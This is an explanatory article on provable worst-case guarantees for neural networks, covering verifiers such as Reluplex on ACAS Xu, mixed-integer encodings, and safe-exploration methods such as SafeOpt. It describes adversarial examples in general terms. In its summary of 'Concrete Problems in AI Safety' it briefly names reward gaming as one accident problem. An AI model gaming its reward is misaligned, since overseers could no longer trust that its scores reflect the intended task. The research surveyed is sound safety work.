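# Provable worst-case guarantees for neural networks: verification and safe exploration

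## What a worst-case guarantee says

A neural network is a mathematical function whose numerical settings are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that the network obeys a stated rule on every input in a stated set, including those never tested. Researchers pursue such proofs in two areas, verification and safe exploration. In verification, they prove bounds on what a trained network can output. In safe exploration, they try to keep a reinforcement learning program, which learns by acting, within safety rules while it is still learning.

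### Networks and specifications

Most networks in this field are feed-forward, meaning that an input vector passes through a fixed sequence of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, layer i computes z_i = ReLU(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), though the last layer often omits the ReLU. The whole network is a function f.

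Each step is simple arithmetic, but the function can be hard to understand. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three ReLUs. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it seems to approximate the maximum, but you can't tell from a glance at the weights how large its error can be.

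An even smaller network is easy to analyse completely. Its first layer comes from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so finding the maximum of y means checking four cases. If both pass, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only h1 passes, y = x1 + x2, and if only h2 passes, y = x1 − x2; both are also at most 2. If neither passes, y is 0. The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, among other points. So the rule "y is at most 2.5" holds everywhere on the square, with a margin of 0.5. The number of possible cases doubles with each added ReLU and exceeds a billion at thirty, so practical methods compute bounds without checking every case.

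That rule is a specification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form: for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y. In the example, X is the square and Y is the set of numbers up to 2.5. The same form covers rules that engineers care about. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, consists of networks that take five measurements and output one of five collision-avoidance advisories for an aircraft. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), one of its specifications is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

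Other requirements are harder to state in this form. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that someone with such a definition would probably not need the network. But we can specify how the network should treat related inputs. For example, small changes to an image should not change its label, and a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender.

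### Why a million passed tests are not a proof

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and count the errors. Suppose a million random tests turn up none. By a rule from medical statistics, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies to drug trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. The network could therefore still fail on three inputs in a million, and even that figure assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which is not true of an adversary's inputs.

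Random testing can miss a failure even in the example network. If the specification were instead "y is at most 1.999999", it would be false, since y reaches 2, but the inputs that violate it would fill only about one four-millionth of the square. A million uniformly random tests would miss all of them with a probability of roughly 78%. A person would catch the error by trying the edge x1 = 1, but when the inputs are thousands of pixels, nobody knows which edge to try.

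This turned out to be normal for image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest pixel change that would make the label wrong. They succeeded for every sample they tried on every network they studied, from small digit readers to AlexNet, then a leading photo classifier. The altered photographs looked unchanged to a person, but AlexNet labelled a whole set of them "ostrich". Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

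In the paper, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after heavy random noise had made them hardly readable, but optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, which lie close to almost every ordinary image but which random tests rarely hit. They said they did not know how common the pockets were.

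The same paper also contains an early attempt at a bound. For each layer of AlexNet, it gives an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but the eight that the paper lists multiply to nearly 800,000, which is too large to rule any out.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations" and found a much faster way to produce them. Researchers then proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them. This made proof attractive, because a defence that has survived the known attacks may fail against the next one, whereas a proof covers every attack within its stated set. Networks are still vulnerable to these perturbations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*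 (2026) is one recent attempt to explain why.

This discovery led to a specification called local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x0 if its answer stays the same for every input within distance ε of x0. In the notation above, X is the ball of radius ε around x0, and Y is the set of outputs in which the original label has the highest score. Researchers often measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel, because that makes X a box with flat sides. They usually summarize a classifier by its certified accuracy at a given ε, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which they can prove local robustness.

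### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets a specification. It returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". A "violated" result should come with a counterexample, which is an input inside X whose output falls outside Y. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a "proved" result is much harder to check independently.

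A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every specification. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples, while Liu and colleagues make that a requirement of completeness. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so a sound but incomplete verifier is useful only if it often gives a definite answer in reasonable time.

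Completeness is possible in principle for ReLU networks. Bollig shows how to translate such a network into formulas of linear arithmetic over the real numbers, with an "or" for the two cases of each ReLU. A known algorithm decides every formula of that kind, but it may take too long to be practical.

The field's annual competition penalises unsoundness heavily. In the 2026 round, a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150, the value of fifteen right answers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers generally do not know the true answers beforehand, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce its counterexample.

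### Three strengths of guarantee

"Guaranteed" can mean quite different things, and the differences matter more than the shared word suggests.

The strongest kind of guarantee holds with certainty for every input in X. For example, the statement that y never exceeds 2.5 on the square is true whether the input is random or chosen by an adversary.

A high-probability guarantee is a proved statement that has at most a stated small probability of being false. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that returns the answer an old classifier gives most often when random noise is added to an image. From 100,000 noisy copies, they calculate a radius within which the new classifier's answer cannot change. Because the sample could be misleading, they chose settings that gave a reported radius at most a 0.1% chance of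 being false. That chance comes from the random draw of noise, not from the choice of perturbation. If the draw was not misleading, the radius holds against every perturbation inside it.

The weakest kind of guarantee holds on average over a distribution of inputs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a set of candidate answers for each input and guarantees that the sets contain the true answer in, say, 90% of cases overall. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the errors may be concentrated in one subgroup. For example, coverage could be 100% for four-fifths of the population and 50% for the rest. According to *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026), a finite amount of calibration data cannot provide a guarantee for each single input unless one assumes something about the distribution.

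Some methods give guaranteed bounds on an average rather than on the worst case. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the probability of a safe output when inputs follow a given distribution.

Probabilistic guarantees are weaker than worst-case ones, but *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes them as more feasible for complex systems and better suited to uncertain environments. The report also notes that they can miss rare events and that they depend on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in practice.

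### Agents that learn by acting

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number that scores each step. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is often a neural network trained to increase the expected total reward.

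Expected reward is an average, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare large loss. Suppose a shortcut gains a robot one point per trip but causes a crash worth −100 on one trip in a thousand. The crashes lower the average reward by only a tenth of a point per trip, so a policy that maximises expected reward will take the shortcut. One can increase the penalty or set a separate limit on expected damage, as constrained MDPs do, but both methods still rely on averages.

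The agent usually starts without the transition probabilities and has to explore by trying actions to see what they do. An image classifier can mislabel a picture during training without doing harm, but a robot arm that tries a bad action can hit something. A proof about the finished policy comes too late to prevent this, so safe exploration also requires that the agent break no safety rule while it is learning. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but the value of what the agent learns there depends on how accurate the simulator is.

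An agent's specification requires its state to be acceptable now and at every later moment, so checking only the present state is not enough. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* uses a small drone that must not hit the ceiling as one example of a safe set. A drone 10 centimetres below the ceiling has not broken this rule, but if it is rising at 3 metres per second, it will crash whatever the controller does. Even with the motors off, it would rise about 46 centimetres before gravity stopped it.

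Control engineers deal with this through invariant sets, which are sets of states that some known controller can keep the system inside forever. For the drone and its ceiling, a state belongs to the set if the height plus the stopping distance v²/2g does not exceed the ceiling's height, where v is the upward speed and g is 9.8 m/s². (For a drone that is level or sinking, only the height counts.) When a rising drone reaches the edge of this set, the controller cuts the thrust. As the drone coasts upward, its stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as its height grows, so it stops no higher than the ceiling. From there it can hover or descend. The agent can experiment freely inside the set, provided that something cuts the thrust in time.

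### What every guarantee depends on

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions. Whether that conclusion holds in the real world depends on the specification, the input set, the model of the environment, and how closely the system analysed matches the system deployed.

The specification may not capture what people want. A locally robust answer is stable but may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label passes every robustness check but is useless. They add that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has altered it, in which case the certificate guarantees that the wrong answer is stable.

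The input set X may leave out inputs that the network will meet in use. A small ball around a photograph contains versions with faint changes to the pixels, but generally not the same scene in rain or fog, or the same photograph rotated by a few degrees. Ideally X would contain exactly the inputs that the network will meet, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. A collection of small regions around the training examples is commonly used instead.

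Drawing a conclusion about events from a fact about a network's outputs requires a model of the environment. A proof can show that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in some situation, but whether two aircraft avoid a collision also depends on how the aircraft and pilots respond. The drone's invariant set assumed that the thrust stops at once. If the motors hold the drone at 3 metres per second for another tenth of a second, it climbs 30 centimetres that the calculation left out. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer guarantees that the drone stays below the ceiling.

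Finally, the network or system covered by the proof may differ from the one in use. Verifiers usually work on a translation of the trained network into a standard file format, and many of them reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, shows the same gap in control, where a digital controller with finitely many possible readings and commands steers a physical system that moves continuously. Rounding doesn't matter for a rule that holds with half a unit to spare, like the bound of 2.5 on the example network, but it can change the verdict close to the boundary. Earlier rounds of the verification competition allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two opposite answers could then, in principle, both count as correct, if one tool proved the original specification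 and another found a counterexample to the slightly relaxed one. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly and specify which software computes the output. This makes the verdict repeatable, although that software also rounds.

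## Safe exploration before deep learning, 1999 to 2016

A safety proof for an agent that is still learning often needs facts that the agent is trying to find out. Between 1999 and 2016, before neural networks became the usual way to represent a policy, researchers working on this problem produced most of the definitions of safe exploration still in use. A policy that is safe under one of these definitions can be unsafe under another.

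### A limit on expected cost

Most later work starts from the constrained MDP, for which the standard reference is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman's book deals with controllers that have several objectives, such as short delays and few losses, and that optimise one of them while keeping the others within limits. In the version that reinforcement learning adopted, each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the task is to

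- maximise the expected total reward
- subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a safety budget. If the transition probabilities are known and the states are few enough, linear programming solves the problem efficiently. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this definition to the fact that cost has the same mathematical form as reward. A designer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and apply ordinary learning methods to the difference, as many deep learning methods did from 2017. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, still state their safety requirement this way.

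Because this definition limits only the expected cost, a policy that occasionally causes a serious accident can count as just as safe as one that never does. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance in each episode of an accident with a cost of 100, and otherwise incurs no cost. Another scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1, but never has an accident. Both have an expected cost of 1 per episode, so both meet a budget of 1, but the first will cause about 100 accidents over 10,000 episodes.

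A budget on expected cost can limit the probability of harm if every step in an unsafe state costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The expected cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A budget of 0.001 therefore limits unsafe episodes to one in a thousand on average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound of this kind and notes that a low probability of harm does not imply a low expected cost. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5, so it would fail a budget of 0.01 even though its probability of harm is exactly 1%.

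Stricter definitions do not average the cost over possible histories. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, published a decade before Altman's book, requires the long-run cost to stay below the limit with probability one, and shows that the best policy often differs from the best one under an expected-cost limit. According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), the only optimal policy under an expected-cost limit may violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from the agent's current state. This is because the limit applies to an average over all possible histories, so the risk an agent may take in one history depends on others that never happened.

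Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of the safety constraint. The strictest require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) argue that most guarantees for constrained MDPs are too weak when a single violation can cause harm, because they hold only in expectation or only after learning has finished.

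### Making every available action safe

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Perkins and Barto restricted the agent's choices in advance instead of using a budget. Any choice left to the agent would be acceptable, so they made no assumption about how it chose.

Perkins and Barto relied on Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number L that falls as the system moves. Energy is the usual example. Friction drains a rolling ball's energy, so we know that the ball will stop, even if we can't tell where. Perkins and Barto proved that if every available action either takes the system into a target set or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ, then the system reaches the target within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is the starting value. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, that means at most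 20 steps. If the system were still outside the target after that many steps, L would have fallen to zero or below, which is impossible because L is positive everywhere outside the target. L also never rises above its starting value on the way, which limits how far the system can stray.

They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. L was the energy the pendulum still lacked. The agent could switch between two controllers that always added energy, so it was certain to reach the top. It succeeded in all of its first ten test trials, taking 25.4 seconds on average. An agent with the least built-in knowledge reached the top within the 900-second limit in only 50.4% of its first ten test trials.

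After 20,000 training trials, however, the safe agent took 21.0 seconds to swing the pendulum up, compared with 18.7 for the unrestricted agent. The fastest way to swing a pendulum up sometimes requires pushing against its motion, which briefly removes energy, and the restriction ruled this out. Perkins and Barto also acknowledged that a suitable Lyapunov function may be hard to find and that the real system has to behave like the model. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) later applied the idea to constrained MDPs.

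Reachability analysis puts fewer restrictions on the learner. An engineer marks the states that the system must never enter, then runs the equations of motion backwards to find every state from which a bad enough disturbance could force the system into one of them, whatever the controller does. These states make up the unsafe set. The rest form an invariant set, and a safe controller takes over from the learner only at the edge of this set. Jeremy Gillula's thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, combines such a controller with a reinforcement learning program and applies them to a quadrotor that must keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moves.

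The size of the unsafe set depends on the disturbances the engineer allows for. The drone rising towards the ceiling at 3 metres per second needed 46 centimetres to stop under gravity alone. If updrafts might accelerate it upwards at up to 2 m/s², the engineer has to allow 58 centimetres. If measurements showed that updrafts never exceed 0.5 m/s², 48 centimetres would be enough, and the agent would have about 9 centimetres more to explore.

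Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, made this kind of adjustment automatic. A real quadrotor learned to control its altitude while the program revised its estimate of the worst disturbance, and the resulting controller outperformed their hand-tuned one. But the safety guarantee now depended on that estimate. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, warned that inaccurate learned constraints may fail to preserve safety, and a later version of their method checks the learned model during flight. Akametalu (2017) describes a demonstration in which a quadrotor started with a controller that did nothing. The quadrotor dropped, the safe controller stopped its fall, and after about a minute of experiments it could roughly follow a set path.

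### Being able to return

Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they will eventually learn to act well. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that these proofs usually assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. This assumption is false for most physical machines (a crashed helicopter can't take off again), so the proofs do not apply to them.

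They therefore defined safety as the ability to return to the starting state. Suppose the agent explores until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time, then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent back with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

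The agent must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the way back is through the upper door in one and the lower door in the other. The wrong door is a trap. Although a way back exists in both worlds, the agent should not set out, because any single return policy has a one-half chance of leading it into the trap.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argued against defining safety by a list of safe states, as reachability analysis does. If an action carries a 1% risk of a trap, an agent that takes it ten times has a 90% chance of avoiding the trap, but an agent that takes it a hundred times has only a 37% chance. The states and actions are the same in both cases, so only the whole policy can count as safe or unsafe. This objection applies where every action carries some risk, but not where disturbances are bounded and the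 system starts in an invariant set.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. They built an environment in which the agent can return home only if a logical formula is true, and the agent doesn't know the truth values of the formula's variables. The agent then has some chance of returning exactly when some assignment of values makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

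Their practical method enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the many possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty wherever they differ. It then solves an ordinary MDP to find the best way home and a constrained MDP to plan exploration. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

They tested the method in a simulation of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, with a rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in craters. Ordinary exploration soon got stuck in one, so it reduced the map's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by only 3,214, compared with 7,680 for the safe method at δ = 0.98. At δ = 0.70 the safe method achieved a reduction of 35,975, but that setting tolerates a 30% chance of never getting home. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all.

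### SafeOpt and the growing safe set

An action can do harm even if the agent can return from it. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) considered such a case in electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad electrode setting can be painful and set back recovery. They wanted to find the best setting while trying only settings that scored at least a threshold h.

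Nobody can do this without prior knowledge, since even the first trial might be harmful. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, therefore needs at least one setting known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L (unrelated to the Lyapunov function above), which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings. Finally, it models the unknown score as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Given some noisy measurements, this model supplies a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, tried or untried. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

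1. Compute a confidence interval for the score of each setting, and keep the lower end as a cautious estimate.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies: lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h.
3. Among the safe settings, pick out those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.
4. Try the one with the widest interval.

Suppose the lower bound at x is 0.6 above the threshold and L is 2. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.6/2 = 0.3 units of x is at or above the threshold and joins the safe set. If a trial at the new edge then gives a lower bound 0.4 above the threshold, the set extends another 0.2 units from that point. But if the true constant were 3, the score could drop by 0.9 over the first 0.3 units and end up 0.3 below the threshold. No finite number of measurements can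 rule out a larger constant, because the score may dip steeply between the measured points.

Under these assumptions, together with limits on the noise and on the function's complexity, Sui and colleagues proved that with high probability every trial is safe and SafeOpt comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. If a better setting lies on the far side of an unsafe region, SafeOpt will never find it. On recorded data from rats with spinal injuries, a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose settings below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set. On film ratings, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor.

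SafeOpt can move directly from any setting to any other, but a rover must pass through the places in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the method to finite MDPs with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before visiting a state, the agent must establish that the state is safe, that it can be reached from the current safe set, and that a path through safe states leads back. SafeMDP therefore combines a threshold on harm with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return, and it needs less computation than their method. However, it assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

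In a test of SafeMDP, also on Martian terrain, a version without the return condition soon got stuck, and one without the safety condition drove across the rim of a crater and attempted a dangerous slope. With both conditions, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action.

The theorem did not cover that run, however. Its confidence intervals extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate. With a 5% allowance for failure, the formula for β can give a value above 8,000 at the first measurement, so the interval extends about 90 standard deviations each way. Turchetta and colleagues used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, about 8% of true values lie below the lower end of such an interval. They explained that guaranteeing safety over many steps at once makes the agent very conservative, and that they wanted to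 show that less cautious settings could be safe in practice.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought this work to a wider audience. It lists five practical problems that could cause machine learning accidents, using an office-cleaning robot as the running example. One is safe exploration, which means the robot should experiment with ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The others are harmful side effects, gaming the reward, supervision that is impractical to provide often, and behaviour in unfamiliar environments.

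In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the paper's five problems. They observed that engineers can often hard-code safeguards, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every failure in advance for an agent that runs a power grid.

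"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes six lines of research, most of them extensions of existing ideas. An agent could explore freely inside a region known to be safe, or take only those risks from which a trusted policy could recover, much as in reachability analysis. It could optimise a measure more sensitive to rare disasters than the average reward. It could also learn from human demonstrations, do its dangerous experiments in a simulator, or ask a person before a risky action, although people may be too slow to judge every case. The paper offers no new guarantee, and its proposal for bounded exploration assumes the agent already knows which region is safe, which SafeOpt has to learn trial by trial. The paper also suggests a shared set of test environments with many different kinds of hidden danger, so that an algorithm could not succeed by memorising one of them.

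*Concrete Problems* treats accidents mainly as technical failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) disputes that emphasis, using self-driving cars as its main example. Companies collect data from cars on public roads to improve their software, which exposes other road users to the learning process. US investigators officially attributed one accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The company had written safety procedures, but staff had largely neglected them.

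## Exact verification and its computational cost, from 2010

The example network has two ReLUs, so checking it exactly took four cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Since 2010, researchers have built verifiers that skip almost all of the cases on some networks. Theorists have also shown that no verifier is likely to do this on every network.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verification method in 2010. Their networks used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of the ReLU. They replaced each sigmoid with an approximation made of straight pieces and gave the result to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. According to *Reluplex*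 (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the method worked only for networks with at most 20 hidden units.

In 2017, general solvers still often failed on larger networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple problems involving networks with 300 ReLUs, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two SMT solvers solved none, and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, quickly solved three that it didn't need to split into cases, but ran out of time on the rest. Katz and colleagues' own program, Reluplex, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

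### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its allowed range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other variables so the equations still hold. It stops when every value is in range, or when a value is out of range and no change to the other variables can compensate for moving it, which proves there is no solution.

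A network's weights give linear equations, but its ReLUs do not. Reluplex therefore treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It searches for a counterexample as follows:

1. Move any out-of-range variable back into range, as in simplex.
2. If some ReLU's output does not match its input, change one of them to fit the other.
3. If that pushes another variable out of range, return to step 1.
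4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases. In one, the ReLU's input is at most zero and its output is zero. In the other, the input is at least zero and the output equals it.

If all the constraints hold at once, the trial values are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the specification is true.

In the example network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2, and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the specification is that y stays below 1.5, so a counterexample needs y ≥ 1.5. With all variables starting at 0, one possible run is:

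- y is too small, so raise it to 1.5. Since y = h1 + h2, h1 becomes 1.5 too.
- The input of the first ReLU is still 0, so raise it to 1.5. Now x1 + x2 must equal 1.5.
- x1 cannot exceed 1, so set x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
- The input of the second ReLU is now 0.5, so raise h2 to 0.5. This brings y to 2, which is still in range.

Everything now agrees, and the point (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. The run never had to split a case.

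True specifications usually take more work to verify, but Reluplex reduces this work by tightening the range of each variable as it runs. Once a ReLU's input can no longer be negative, or can no longer be positive, that ReLU needs no split. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had first stored the advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs (the distance to the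 intruder, two angles and two speeds) and computes a score for each of five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

The study checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Outcome | Total time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
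| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
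| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

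Of the 171 checks, Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The settled cases took about ten days of computing. Property 1 alone required 1.5 million case splits, a negligible fraction of 2^300.

Each proof covers a precisely defined box of inputs. For property 3, the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second, and the aircraft's is at least 980. The proof holds for every point in that box but does not apply to an intruder 1,900 feet away.

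Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. The counterexample to property 8, by contrast, revealed a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the plan was to retrain the network.

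They also tested local robustness at five input points. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1, more than 2,000 times as long.

All of these results have two limits. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on rounding error did not guarantee soundness. The proofs also cover single advisories rather than whole encounters, which researchers modelled later.

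### Turning ReLUs into switches

Gurobi did badly in that comparison partly, perhaps, because of how the problem was written. It solves mixed-integer programs, which are linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU fits this format if a variable a acts as a switch, equal to 1 when the ReLU passes its input on and 0 when it outputs zero. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an encoding that needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's input z. If l is negative and u is positive, the output h must satisfy:

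- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. The four constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

In the example network, both ReLU inputs lie between −2 and 2, so the problem of finding the largest output becomes:

- maximise y = h1 + h2
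- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2·(1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 2·a2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2·(1 − a2)
- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

The answer is 2, as before. To find it, a solver usually begins by letting a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. This is a relaxation, meaning a simpler set of constraints that allows every value the network can produce and some it can't. Any upper bound on the relaxed problem therefore also holds for the network. Here the relaxed maximum is 3, so the solver has not yet proved that y is at most 2.5.

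If we had known only that the ReLU inputs lie between −10 and 10, the encoding would still be exact, but the relaxed maximum would be 11. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi an encoding with a single "very large" constant in place of l and u. The 2023 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes such encodings as compact but notes that their relaxations are often poor and depend heavily on the constants.

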